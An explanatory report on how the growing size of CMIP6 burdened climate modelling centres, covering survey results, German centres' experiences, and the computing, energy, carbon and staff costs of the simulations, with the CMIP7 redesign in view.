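# The burden of taking part in CMIP6, the redesign of CMIP7, and the lessons for shared evaluation of AI models

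## What CMIP asks of a climate modelling centre, and how the request grew

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), climate modelling centres in many countries run the same computer experiments and publish the results in a common format. The project is part of the World Climate Research Programme and has run in phases since the mid-1990s. Researchers use the results to test models against observations, study how the climate works and project how it may change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, is separate from CMIP but draws heavily on its results.

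The sixth phase, CMIP6, was the largest so far, and its size became a problem for the participating centres. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) presents the design of the seventh phase as partly a response to that problem.

### Coupled models and common experiments

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and calculates, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between them. A coupled model does the same for the ocean, sea ice and land, which exchange heat and water with the atmosphere as the simulation runs. Atmosphere-only models lack this exchange, so modellers have to prescribe the sea surface temperatures. Durack, Taylor and colleagues point out in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* that such experiments could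 not simulate future climate, because it depends partly on how the ocean responds. Earth system models add the carbon cycle and often atmospheric chemistry, so modellers can prescribe carbon dioxide emissions and have the model calculate how much stays in the air.

If two centres find different amounts of warming, the gap may come from how they built their models or from how they set up their experiments. Running the same experiment removes the second possibility. In FANGIO, an early comparison from the late 1980s, modellers imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. By comparing the results, they concluded that cloud feedbacks (changes in cloud that strengthen or weaken a warming) were the main reason the models disagreed about climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a given rise in carbon dioxide.

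Researchers call such an exercise a model intercomparison project, or MIP. A group of researchers designs a set of experiments on one scientific question, to be run with many models. A centre that joins gives up some control, because it follows someone else's experimental design and lets the whole research community examine the results. Durack and colleagues recall that before MIPs existed, a modelling group or its close collaborators typically analysed the group's output.

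The Charney report of 1979, an influential assessment of carbon dioxide and climate, was based on five runs from only two American groups, Syukuro Manabe's at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory and James Hansen's at NASA. In *Requirements for a global data infrastructure in support of CMIP6*, Balaji, Taylor and colleagues (2018) expected CMIP6 to include more than 100 models from over 40 centres in 27 countries.

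### One centre's way through a phase

A centre entering CMIP6 with one new model starts by obtaining the forcing datasets. These are prescribed inputs that represent external influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gas concentrations, aerosol emissions, volcanic eruptions, the sun's output and changes in land use. All centres need to use the same inputs for their results to be comparable.

Modellers then have to bring the model to a stable state, a stage they call spin-up. They tune the model and run it under the conditions of 1850 until it has nearly stopped drifting, which can take a long time because parts of the ocean adjust over centuries to millennia. If the model were still warming from drift, that warming would be hard to separate from the effect of any carbon dioxide added later. CMIP has never prescribed how long spin-up should last or how to do it. Dunne and colleagues offer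 only guidance, for instance that any remaining drift in surface temperature should ideally stay well below 1 °C per century. All of this computing is done before the first experiment and is left out of the list of experiments.

Next comes the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate), the small set of experiments that every participating model must run. In CMIP6 there were four:

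- *amip*: the atmosphere alone, over observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice from 1979 onwards, as a check against the observational record.
- *piControl*: the coupled model under the constant conditions of 1850, as a baseline that reveals drift and natural variability.
- *abrupt-4xCO2*: a run that branches off from the control with four times the carbon dioxide, from which researchers estimate climate sensitivity.
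- *1pctCO2*: another branch, in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and so doubles in about 70 years.

The centre also had to simulate the historical period from 1850. The size of an experiment is usually measured in simulated years, or years of model climate; *abrupt-4xCO2*, for example, required 150. Centres often repeat an experiment from different starting states to separate the effect of the forcing from chance variations in the weather. Each repeat is called an ensemble member and takes about as much computing as the original run.

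Running the DECK qualifies a centre to take part, and it can then choose which MIPs to support. *Coordinating an operational data distribution network for CMIP6 data* (Denvil, Ames and colleagues) describes how that choice worked. The organisers sorted experiments into three tiers of importance and output variables into three levels of priority. To take part in a MIP, a centre had to run its top-tier experiments, but the rest were optional. Centres had to make these decisions early, because the designers of one MIP often wanted output from the DECK or from another MIP's experiments. If a centre hadn't saved a variable during a run, it might have to run the experiment again.

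Each centre's software writes simulation output in its own format, so staff convert it to the common format with either a shared tool called the Climate Model Output Rewriter or their own programs. Another tool, PrePARE, then checks each file's name, variable names, time period and descriptive labels against the agreed standards. A file must pass these checks before it can be published.

The centre publishes its files on the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), a worldwide network of data sites that users can search as one archive. Large sites also publish for some smaller centres that have no site of their own. The centre also describes its model, registers a title and a list of authors so that others can cite the data, and keeps its own backup. When somebody finds an error after publication, the centre records it publicly, withdraws the files and publishes a corrected version, and every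 site that holds a copy has to replace it.

### From 11 experiments to 312

The early comparisons required little of modelling centres. FANGIO's organisers collected simple averages from a simulated month of July. Its successor, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, gave many participants their first chance to run their model beyond a single annual cycle, and the American institute that coordinated the project supplied the computer time. The first phase of CMIP collected simulations of the present climate, and the second added an experiment with rising carbon dioxide. CMIP3, in the mid-2000s, added simulations of the historical period and future scenarios. Specialists from outside the core group also began to attach their own experiments in this phase. In 2003, cloud feedback researchers contributed a run with doubled carbon dioxide and a matching control.

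CMIP5 followed directly on CMIP3. Denvil and colleagues give these totals, with the CMIP6 volume as an expectation (a petabyte, PB, is a thousand terabytes, TB):

| Phase | Experiments | Volume of output |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 11 | 40 TB |
| CMIP5 | 97 | 2 PB |
| CMIP6 | 312 | about 20 PB |

Finer grids explain little of the growth in archived data from CMIP3 to CMIP5. Balaji and colleagues calculate that halving the width of the grid cells doubles their number in each horizontal direction and generally requires time steps half as long, so it takes 2³, or eight, times as much computing. The saved output grows only by a factor of 2², or four, because a monthly average remains one number per cell per month however short the time step. In general, the data volume *V* grows with computing capacity *C* as *V* ∝ *C*<sup>2/3</sup>. Resolution roughly doubled between CMIP3 and CMIP5, which should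 have quadrupled the archive, but the archive grew fiftyfold.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about twelve to complexity, meaning more experiments and longer lists of variables as models began to include chemistry and the carbon cycle. More centres also joined. Most of the growth therefore came from people asking for more, rather than from faster computers.

The growth alarmed the people who ran the archive, and in 2014 CMIP's parent working group set up an infrastructure panel in response, as Balaji and colleagues recount. The panel forecast that CMIP6 would produce 18 PB. Its members judged that CMIP6's new structure, a small core with MIPs around it, had if anything slowed the rate of growth. By these figures they were right, since the archive was expected to grow about tenfold from CMIP5 to CMIP6, after an earlier fiftyfold rise. But because CMIP5 had already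 reached 2 PB, the slower growth would still add about 16 PB, far more than the centres had handled before.

The number of experiments varies between sources. Balaji and colleagues took their count of 287 from the project's online register on 17 August 2018, while the register was still changing, and the figure of 312 is from a later paper. Timing cannot fully explain the gap, since CMIP's *WGCM Infrastructure Panel* page already gave the number as "over 300" at about the time of the lower count. The two papers also differ on phases that were long over, with 11 against 12 experiments for CMIP3 and 97 against about 50 for CMIP5. They probably differ over when variants of an experiment count as separate experiments, though neither gives its rule. CMIP formally accepted, or endorsed, 21 MIPs at first and two more by 2018. Dunne and colleagues put the final number at 22, but a difference of one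 does not affect the argument.

The size of the CMIP6 archive is hard to establish because published totals may include copies of the same data. *Building the Next Generation Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF2)* (Hoffman, Foster and Ames, 2022) puts the ESGF's CMIP6 holdings at more than 20 PB in August 2021. *Disseminating essential climate data CMIP and ESGF* (2021), from CEDA, a British data centre that held about 3 PB of the output, also gives 20 PB for the whole project. Both figures are in line with the forecast, but the ESGF2 figure probably includes copies, since large sites replicate one another's data, typically keeping two or three copies in all. The same paper lists CMIP5 at over 5 PB, two and a half times the usual figure of 2 PB. If copies inflated the CMIP6 total to the same degree, the modelling centres had produced nearer 8 PB of distinct output by August 2021, with more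 still to come, and the 20 PB is what the world's data centres had to store.

Either way, this was much less than the designers of the MIPs had asked for. The panel estimated that one model running every experiment and saving every variable would generate about 800 TB, and a hundred such models 80 PB. The forecast of 18 PB came from a 2016 survey of what centres intended to do, so they planned from the outset to deliver less than a quarter of the full request by volume.

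### Who asks, who pays, who gets the credit

Burden was hardly an issue in the first years of CMIP. The participants knew one another and agreed on the details together. They also analysed their own simulations, so anyone who asked for an extra variable would probably have to produce it too.

Open data changed this, and science benefited greatly. Researchers without a model or a supercomputer could now study output from dozens of models. The users came to include people working on health, agriculture, water and migration, and they far outnumber the people who build and run the models. Balaji and colleagues contrast this wide use with the Large Hadron Collider, which produces about as much data, but data that interest hardly anyone except high-energy physicists.

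The designers of each MIP asked for what their own question required. In a hypothetical but typical case, a group that studies clouds wants ten more daily variables from the control run. The group adds a few lines to its request and gets a better paper, while each participating centre has to write out, convert, check and store the ten variables. Every such request can be reasonable on its own, but more than twenty MIPs make them, and the total work falls on the same few dozen centres. Nobody has to weigh the value of an extra variable against the work of producing it.

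Dunne and colleagues write that the investment falls mostly on the modelling community, while the benefit goes to those whom the scientific literature credits for the analysis. Balaji and colleagues had made much the same point seven years earlier, adding that the costs were "burdensome and poorly understood" among the people who requested, designed and used the experiments. CMIP6's citation service gave the datasets permanent identifiers, so that an author could credit one centre's simulations by citing them instead of thanking CMIP as a whole. That helps a centre show its funders that people use its work, but it doesn't pay for computing, and registering the datasets was one more task for the centre.

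The people who kept the archive running were in a similar position. Most ESGF sites had little or no formal funding, and volunteers wrote some of the critical software. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the largest sites, shut down its ESGF data node in July 2025, according to CMIP, which says all CMIP6 data will remain available for the foreseeable future.

The centres benefit from taking part, since outsiders test their models more thoroughly than any one centre could. They were also free to decline most of the work, and the gap between 80 PB and 18 PB shows that they meant to use that freedom. But even reading through some 300 experiments takes effort, and the organisers' attempt to present everything in one consolidated form made it look like a single enormous demand. Dunne and colleagues note that the centres also put themselves under pressure, because they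 were eager to finish all their simulations, including the optional ones, in time for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. Many centres said afterwards, in a community survey and elsewhere, that the work had been too much.

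## What modelling centres and data users complained of after CMIP6

In early 2022 CMIP's organisers ran an online survey on what had gone well and badly in CMIP6, and received 318 responses. O'Rourke (2022), in *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes*, presented the results that November to the working group that oversees CMIP. O'Rourke directs the CMIP International Project Office, whose small staff has coordinated the project since March 2022. Her slides are the broadest evidence of how people saw the burden, but they combine answers from people who ran the models and people who only used the data.

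### Who answered

About 85% of respondents were from high-income countries. By region, 48% were from Europe, 24% from North America, 11% from Asia, 4% from Africa and 3% from South America. Modelling centre staff, data analysts, MIP leaders and people who ran the archive filled in the same form, and they could tick more than one role. Respondents were also asked whether they were answering for an institution or for themselves. O'Rourke's percentages don't separate the two, so a reply for a whole centre seems to have counted the same as one from a single researcher.

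In their call for responses, CMIP's organisers said they were "very keen" to hear from data users in research and policy. An earlier plan in *CMIP6 Survey*, by Lamarque, Arblaster and colleagues, listed modelling groups, infrastructure providers, MIP and forcing groups, and downstream users as separate audiences, and left open whether there would be one survey or several.

O'Rourke reports that converting output to the common format was a considerable burden on centres and may have limited wider participation. The centres best able to confirm this are those that stayed out of CMIP6 because the work was too much, and they had the least reason to answer the survey, which weakens this finding in particular. The CMIP International Project Office's *CMIP6 Community Survey Results* (2023) acknowledged that some groups were underrepresented and said CMIP's panels would work out how to reach them.

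### The complaints

Most respondents liked the basic design. The formulation of the DECK satisfied 87%, and the variables chosen as its core output satisfied 78%. Respondents also wanted to keep the structure of a DECK surrounded by MIPs.

Modelling centres and data users complained mainly about the work that CMIP6 involved. The high number of MIPs and experiments burdened the centres, as did the pressure to finish in time for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. Respondents found the data request too long and complex, with too many versions. Centres found the forms for documenting their models so burdensome and confusing that many left them incomplete, and few users consulted the documentation. O'Rourke doesn't report how many people made each point, so it's hard to say how widespread the complaints were.

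Respondents complained most often about late forcing data, and 45% were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with its timing. The delays caused the most trouble for the future scenarios, which centres had to run last and which IPCC authors were waiting for. Respondents wanted the forcing datasets produced centrally, with proper funding and time for testing. A new set would take three years to produce, according to one estimate.

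Two other results suggest that the size of CMIP6 bothered people less. Some respondents wrote that CMIP had become too large, but only 14% said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. There were complaints about the number of MIPs, but also proposals for new ones.

The proposals are weaker evidence than they look, because WCRP asked in its *CMIP Community next steps survey* what themes a new MIP should cover, if there were to be one. O'Rourke also doesn't say whether the people who proposed new MIPs were the ones who had complained. Still, the demand was real, and some of it came from the centres. CMIP (2023) described CMIP6Plus, an extension of CMIP6 that lets new MIPs use the existing infrastructure, as a response to modelling groups' requests for continued support of CMIP's broadening activities. A centre can want fewer experiments overall and still want another on the subject it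 studies, without contradicting itself.

### Does the 14% understate the burden?

Data users don't run the experiments, so if they made up most of the sample, their answers could hide a serious complaint among the modelling centres. O'Rourke doesn't split the satisfaction figures by role, so this can't be checked directly, but simple arithmetic limits how large the effect could be.

Suppose that the 14% who were dissatisfied all worked at modelling centres. If centre staff were half of those who answered the question, at most 28% of them were dissatisfied. If they were a third, at most 42% were. A majority of centre staff could have been dissatisfied only if they made up less than 28% of the sample. Discontent could therefore have been widespread at the centres, but only if their staff were a fairly small minority of respondents and gave nearly all the dissatisfied answers.

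The wording of the question is probably a bigger problem than the mix of respondents. The form asked how satisfied people were with CMIP6's "size and scale", as one of four aspects of its overall structure. A modeller might think that some 300 experiments, most of them optional, were right for the science and still have spent two exhausting years on the ones their centre chose. The form did not ask how much computing or staff time CMIP6 had taken, or whether a centre had dropped other work for it, so the 14% measures opinion of the design rather than the burden of taking part.

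The 45% for late forcing data is easier to interpret, since a missed delivery date is a specific failing. It also stands out because many data users never handle forcing datasets. But the form let them answer "not applicable". If O'Rourke left those answers out, the 45% describes a smaller group with more direct experience of the problem, and it would be misleading to conclude that about three times as many people minded the delays as minded the size.

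The organisers read the survey in two slightly different ways. O'Rourke's suggestions for CMIP7 included "Fewer experiments!" Two days later, at the same meeting, Durack and Mizielinski (2022) gave the infrastructure panel's view in *CMIP6*. They too listed the burden of two dozen MIPs, but added that CMIP needed to stress that only the DECK was compulsory. On that view, part of the trouble was a misunderstanding that better communication could fix.

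### What the centres' own accounts add

A working document from DICAD, a project that helped German centres produce and publish their CMIP6 data, suggests that better communication would not have been enough. The document collects the project's lessons and includes notes from a discussion among the participants. Most of the difficulties it describes arose in experiments that the centres had already decided to run.

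The participants said the bottleneck was converting model output to the common format. CMIP kept changing its standard for variables, so the conversion software and the program that checked the files were sometimes inconsistent. One participant said a centre could either run its model before the data request was final and then spend a lot of effort supplying whatever was missing, or wait for the final request and then make time-consuming changes to the model's output before starting the runs. Another wanted CMIP7 to freeze the request as soon as the first model began to run.

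It also wasn't clear whose job the conversion was. Researchers who could already analyse their model's raw output had little to gain from converting it, and they put papers and conference talks first. Institutes therefore hired student assistants for short periods. The students had missed the official workshops and needed separate training, and they didn't stay long enough to grasp how CMIP6 worked. One participant said the data standard had become so complicated that modellers could no longer comply with it.

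Storage also ran short. The centres had applied for enough disk space to hold the experiments, but during the slow conversion they had to keep the raw output as well as the converted copy. Other projects temporarily gave up more than 500 TB. The computing centre also gave priority to the high-resolution scenario runs of two German models, which then finished in about two months. The German contribution therefore depended partly on help that a smaller centre, or one without a national computing facility, might not have been able to get.

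The centres had chosen from the start to deliver much less data than the MIPs requested. But at the time of the discussion in these notes, the archive held less than 10 PB of an expected 20 PB. One participant said this was because centres lacked staff, computing and storage and had underestimated the work. Some of the missing data was only delayed. Durack (2023), in *CMIPnext*, later gave a total of nearly 26 PB, although it may include copies.

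Documentation was similarly incomplete across the whole project. CMIP6 had 48 participating institutions. By November 2022, according to Durack and Mizielinski, 24 groups had described their models, 16 had described their computers and performance, and 4 had documented how closely their runs followed the experimental protocol. The forms for the last two tasks had come out only within the previous year, which explains some of the gap. By then most centres had long finished their main simulations and had little reason to go back and document them.

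Records of what centres left out are harder to interpret, because they seldom give the reason. The register *CMIP6 Source IDs* lists the MIPs each model was meant to join beside those it actually joined. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2 was meant to join MIPs on the ocean and on sea ice but did not, and it joined one on aerosols and chemistry that was not in the plan. That could reflect strain or just a change of interest. E3SM's *CMIP7 Data Request*, a page for the team behind the US Department of Energy's Earth system model, notes that the team's routine runs for CMIP6 included only one or two future scenarios. This looks like the ordinary selectivity that CMIP6's rules were meant to allow.

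Some scientists objected mainly to the purpose of the work. Bjorn Stevens, who helped to design CMIP6 and is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, argued in *A Perspective on the Future of CMIP* (2024) that CMIP's operational burden had grown until serving the IPCC became its driving purpose. In its summary of the article, the institute said that using research infrastructure in this way "suffocates scientific creativity". One DICAD participant expected CMIP to have a lower priority at the institute in future. This was a single remark in a discussion, but the institute had been part of CMIP since the beginning.

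### The same complaints after CMIP5

Little of this was new. In 2013 the organisers had sent a survey on CMIP5 to 101 representatives of modelling groups and other parts of the climate community, and 50 had replied by October. Eyring and Stouffer (2013), in *Synthesis WCRP Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 5 (CMIP5) Survey*, summarised the answers. The two surveys match closely on the main complaints:

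| Subject | After CMIP5 | After CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Too many for many groups | High number of MIPs and experiments a burden on centres |
| Forcing data | Produced very late | Delays the most cited complaint |
| Output list | Still changing late in the process | Too long and complex, too many versions |
| IPCC deadline | Little time between data release and deadline | High pressure to finish in time |
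| Model documentation | Hard to use, forms did not fit the models | Burdensome, often incomplete, little used |

Eyring and Stouffer reported some answers from modelling groups and data users separately, and the number of experiments was listed as "overwhelming for many groups" in the data users' column. Users had their own reason to object, because when each centre runs a different selection from a long list, few experiments have results from enough models to compare. If users in 2022 thought the same way, the mix of respondents explains less of the low 14% than it first seems to.

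The modelling groups suggested cutting both the mandatory core and the optional experiments, but they also saw some advantage in the project's size. They said it had been a chance to get more resources than their institute normally had and to work together more closely. A big international commitment can help a centre argue for a new computer or more staff, which may be one reason why centres took on more than they had to. Another possible reason is given in a comment that CMIP5's system of priorities had helped, although "there was still a sense that doing more was better".

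Modelling groups suggested splitting CMIP into several MIPs, so that each group could join only those that interested it, and CMIP6 did much the same. In a later presentation, Eyring traced CMIP6's design to the 2013 survey and two years of consultation, and climatechange.ie's *Progress in climate modelling* says the new structure was meant to reduce the burden on modelling groups. Yet by Denvil and colleagues' count the number of experiments more than tripled from CMIP5 to CMIP6, and Durack later put the CMIP6 total slightly higher, at 322. Centres were freer to decline experiments, but this did not stop MIP designers from asking for more. By the end of 2020, Lamarque and colleagues judged that many of the concerns from the CMIP5 survey were still valid and saw little point in repeating the survey.

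### "CMIP fatigue"

The strain on centres is sometimes called "CMIP fatigue", an informal label with no agreed definition. No study has measured fatigue. The surveys and the organisers' presentations use the word "burden".

Their language became stronger over time. In 2022 O'Rourke listed "Reduce burden on modelling centres" among the suggestions for CMIP7. Durack's list from August 2023 is almost the same, but refers to a "huge burden". Hewitt, Flato and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data from the Coupled Model Intercomparison* that a community consultation had shown it was "unsustainable" for centres to continue as in earlier phases. O'Rourke's figures alone don't justify the word "unsustainable". The German account comes closer to justifying it, but covers only one country, which has a well-funded computing centre.

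Measuring fatigue would require asking the same centres in successive phases how much staff time CMIP took and whether they meant to do less next time. The 2013 and 2022 surveys can't be used for this, because the first went to 101 selected people and the second was open to anyone. In the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024), 27 of the 28 centres that answered the relevant question intended to contribute to the first set of CMIP7 experiments. This suggests that fatigue had not made centres ready to leave, although those that had already lost interest may not have replied.

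## What the simulations cost in computing, energy and time

The CMIP6 community survey didn't cover how much computing the project had taken. Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024) filled part of that gap, mostly for European centres, in *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*. They used twelve measures that Balaji, Maisonnave and colleagues (2017) had proposed in *CPMIP*, a paper on comparing the computing performance of climate models. A centre can collect these measures during its normal runs without special software. In *Measurements of real computational performance of ESMs*, Balaji (2016) listed questions that such measures should help answer, including how much computing capacity a centre needs for a campaign like CMIP6.

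### The measures and the formulas

A supercomputer has thousands of processor cores, and a climate model divides its grid among hundreds or thousands of them. One core working for one hour is a core-hour. Five of the measures matter most for the cost of taking part:

- *Simulated years per day*: how many years of model climate the model completes in 24 hours of running.
- *Actual simulated years per day*: the same, but counting the time a run spends waiting in the machine's queue or interrupted.
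- *Core-hours per simulated year*: the computing that one year of model climate takes.
- *Joules per simulated year*: the electricity it takes.
- *Data output cost*: the core-hours per simulated year with output switched on, divided by the same figure with output off. A value of 1.05 means that writing the output adds 5%.

The first and third are linked. A model that runs on *P* cores and completes *S* simulated years per day uses 24 × *P* ÷ *S* core-hours per simulated year. The cost of a set of experiments then follows from its length:

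- core-hours = simulated years × core-hours per simulated year
- energy = simulated years × joules per simulated year
- carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity × data-centre overhead
- days of running = simulated years ÷ simulated years per day

Carbon intensity is the mass of CO2 equivalent emitted per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 3.6 billion joules). CO2 equivalent expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The overhead covers cooling and the building's other needs. At an overhead of 1.35, the data centre uses 35% more electricity than its computers do.

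### Who supplied the figures

Acosta and colleagues obtained figures for 33 model configurations from 14 institutions, which ran them on 14 supercomputers. Most of the institutions belonged to IS-ENES3, a European project on climate modelling infrastructure, but American, Indian and Brazilian centres also contributed. The paper confusingly calls the configurations "experiments", though they are versions of models rather than experiments in CMIP's sense. In *Answer from authors to Reviewer 1 comments*, Acosta and colleagues confirmed that they covered only a subset of CMIP6, which had 124 models by the reviewer's count.

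The project's earlier report, *CPMIP performance metrics and community advice* by Acosta, Palomas and Paronuzzi (2021), describes the data collection. Centres filled in a shared spreadsheet, and the coordinators surveyed them before, during and after their runs. When a value was orders of magnitude away from the others, the coordinators asked the centre to check it. Three institutions could not supply some of the harder measures because they lacked time or staff or had already replaced the machine.

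The centres reported that performance on the same machine varied by less than 10%, but the data have larger problems. Two of the paper's tables give different core-hours for models from the French group CNRM-CERFACS, and only one table's figures fit the formula linking cores, speed and core-hours. The abstract's total of 40,000 simulated years for CMIP6 can't be right, because the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in France alone counted 75,000 useful years. Individual rows that agree with the formulas are safer to use than the paper's totals.

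### How much the models differ

The coarse version of the Max Planck Institute's model used 379 core-hours per simulated year and completed 55.6 simulated years a day. A version of the British model HadGEM3 with ocean cells a twelfth of a degree wide used 588,931 core-hours per simulated year and took two days to complete each one. Much of the difference comes from the HadGEM3 version having about 400 times as many grid points.

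Models of the same size also differ in how much computing time they need. IPSL's model and the coarse-resolution version of HadGEM3 both have about 11 million grid points, but IPSL's used 1,900 core-hours per simulated year, while HadGEM3 used 13,392 at the UK Met Office. Their core-hours differed by a factor of seven but their energy use by a factor of four, probably in part because core-hours on different machines are not equivalent.

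The computing needed to write output depended on where a model ran. For the coarse version of HadGEM3, writing output added 3% at the Met Office and 41% at another British institution, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC). Acosta and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the machine or from how the centre had set up the output. In most models, 5–15% of the computing went to exchanging data between components, such as the atmosphere and ocean, and waiting for the slowest one.

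### A thousand simulated years

The Met Office ran the coarse HadGEM3 on 2,232 cores at 4 simulated years per day, so each simulated year took 24 × 2,232 ÷ 4 = 13,392 core-hours. It also ran a finer version. For 1,000 simulated years, the formulas give:

| | Coarse version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| Width of grid cells, atmosphere / ocean | 1.875° / 1° | 0.8° / 0.25° |
| Cores | 2,232 | 4,320 |
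| Core-hours | 13.4 million | 62.8 million |
| Electricity for computing | 138 MWh | 647 MWh |
| CO2 equivalent | 16 tonnes | 76 tonnes |
| Days at the model's own speed | 250 | 606 |
| Days including queues and interruptions | 282 | 758 |

The carbon figures use the Met Office's carbon intensity of 87 kg per MWh and its overhead of 1.35. A June article on the growing cost of climate simulations (CMIP, 2026) uses a representative price of €0.02 per core-hour. At that price, the coarse version would cost about €270,000 and the finer one €1.26 million, although the price is for a newer machine than the Met Office used.

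If the 1,000 years consist of ten ensemble members of 100 years each, and all ten run at once, the coarse version finishes in 25 days instead of 250. The core-hours, energy and carbon stay the same, but the centre needs 22,320 cores at a time, about 9% of the machine. This works only because the members are independent. A centre can't split up a long control run or a spin-up this way, because each year starts from the state the previous one ended in.

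Doubling the resolution halves the width of the cells, which as a rule takes eight times the computing. At double its resolution, the coarse version would need 107 million core-hours and about 1,100 MWh, and would produce about 130 tonnes of emissions. The running time would depend on how many cores the centre could get. With four times as many, each core would handle as many cells as before, but the time steps would be half as long, so the run would take 500 days instead of 250. Keeping it at 250 days would require eight times as many cores, all working as efficiently as the original ones.

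The finer HadGEM3 shows that the rule is only approximate. Its atmospheric cells are less than half as wide as the coarse version's and its ocean cells a quarter as wide, yet it used only 4.7 times the core-hours. The coarse version may have run on too many cores for its size. It had about 5,000 grid points per core, compared with 33,000 in the finer version, so its cores probably spent more of their time exchanging data.

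Access to the computer can affect how long a simulation takes as much as the choice of model does. NERC ran the coarse HadGEM3 slightly faster than the Met Office did, at 4.25 simulated years per day, but queues and interruptions reduced this to 1.06. At that rate, 1,000 simulated years would have taken 943 days, or more than two and a half years. NorESM2, a Norwegian model, had the largest loss. Its speed fell by 78%, which Acosta and colleagues call an overhead of 78%, so its runs took 4.6 times as long. At half the institutions the loss was below 20%, but some of these counted only time in the queue, so the true range may be narrower.

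### The carbon footprint

Acosta and colleagues put the carbon footprint of CMIP6 simulations at eight institutions or model groups at 1,692 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. This doesn't cover the whole project, which had 49 registered institutions by their count. The Met Office accounts for 868 tonnes, more than half. Acosta and colleagues attribute its high energy use to the 10.4 petabytes of data it had to keep, but their formula doesn't include storage. The Met Office used an average of about 720 million joules per simulated year, which is within the range of its own models, so the size of the models and the number of years simulated are enough to explain its total energy use.

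The Italian centre CMCC reported one of the larger carbon footprints, 329 tonnes for only 965 simulated years. This is probably an overestimate, as Acosta and colleagues suspect. CMCC's energy use and core-hours imply 224 watts per core, while no other model in the table exceeds 20. At 20 watts, its footprint would be about 30 tonnes and the total nearer 1,400. NERC's figure is too low. It reported zero because it bought electricity on a green tariff, but at the Met Office's carbon intensity its share would have been 58 tonnes.

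A centre's carbon footprint is a poor measure of how much work it did. IPSL used seven times as much energy as the European EC-Earth group, but their footprints were similar, at 172 and 165 tonnes, because French electricity has a much lower carbon intensity.

The eight groups' CMIP6 runs, which took several years, emitted about as much carbon as the Earth sciences department at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center does in two years. The department had about 80 people and an annual footprint of nearly 800 tonnes, including 397 from computing and 255 from travel. An anonymous referee of the paper by Acosta and colleagues roughly estimated that air travel for CMIP had emitted at least as much carbon as the computing, and possibly ten times as much. The referee also objected to counting the costs without the benefits. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that carbon was a minor part of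 the burden on centres compared with computing time and staff.

### Runs and work outside the count

The 1,692 tonnes cover only "useful" simulated years, meaning those that produced data of scientific value, whether or not the centre shared them. Spin-up, tuning and discarded runs are left out. Five groups reported their core-hours both ways:

| | Useful core-hours (millions) | Total core-hours (millions) | Total ÷ useful |
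|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CERFACS | 160 | 365 | 2.3 |
| IPSL | 150 | 320 | 2.1 |
| NorESM2 | 27 | 80 | 2.9 |
| EC-Earth | 31 | 46 | 1.5 |
| DKRZ (German Climate Computing Centre) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

Together they used 817 million core-hours, but the carbon count covers only the 374 million that were useful, so it omits more than half of their computing. If the ratio of total to useful core-hours were the same across all eight institutions, and CMCC's entry were corrected, the footprint would be about 3,000 tonnes. This estimate is rough because the Met Office did not report a total.

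The ratio is probably more useful for planning. A centre that budgets only for the listed experiments may need twice as much computing as it expects. But not all of the extra computing is due to CMIP, because centres also tune and test new models for their own research and would have done part of this work anyway.

Five groups also reported the staff time spent running the simulations, which totalled 922 person-months, or about 77 years of full-time work. CMCC reported the least, at 7 person-months, and CNRM-CERFACS the most, at 450. IPSL reported 200. These figures exclude building the models, which continues between CMIP phases and, as Balaji, Maisonnave and colleagues point out, takes large teams of specialists in the atmosphere, the ocean, chemistry and the land. The data needs further work after a run, and storing it costs extra.

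For CMIP7, the organisers want to measure the missing runs as well. The reporting form from CMIP IPO, the project office, has separate entries for production, tuning and discarded runs. Filling it in would add to centres' other paperwork. In January, CMIP (2026) changed collection from "mandatory" to "strongly recommended" in its guidelines, *Metrics to quantify performance, energy and CO₂ footprint of CMIP7 simulations*. The survey of centres was to begin in February 2026, according to CMIP's *Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprint Task Team* page. *Towards standardised metrics of performance, energy and carbon footprint for CMIP experiments*, an abstract by Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2026) for a conference that May, describes the plan but gives no results.

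### Why faster computers have not lightened the load

Centres have used most of the gain in computing power to run bigger simulations. In its June article, CMIP attributes the growing demand for computing to finer grids, more processes in each model, and the combined number of models, experiments and ensemble members. Acosta and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's resolution and its speed. They concluded that most centres with finer grids had used more cores to maintain their usual speed. The waiting time therefore stayed about the same while core-hours rose.

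A centre that left its model unchanged would also gain less than the figures for new supercomputers suggest. Individual cores have improved slowly since power and heat began to limit their clock speeds, so manufacturers add more cores instead. A model with a fixed grid can use only a limited number of them. When the Met Office ran another British model, UKESM1, on four times as many cores as NERC did, the model ran about twice as fast and used nearly twice the core-hours per simulated year. The two machines were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding cores, but it is consistent with the argument of Balaji and colleagues that a model at fixed resolution eventually stops getting faster without better hardware or algorithms.

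Climate models also use a shrinking share of a computer's theoretical peak speed. Programs could reach about 50% of peak on the Cray supercomputers of the 1980s, and 10% was considered satisfactory on the clusters that followed. By 2017, Balaji and colleagues wrote, the share had fallen to single digits on the newest designs. Climate models spend much of their time moving data rather than calculating. Their code is also large and old, and adapting it to graphics processors and other accelerators takes years. CMIP reports that over the past 15 years, the peak speed of the top machines has doubled about every two years but their performance per watt only every 2.4 years, so the fastest machines need more and more power.

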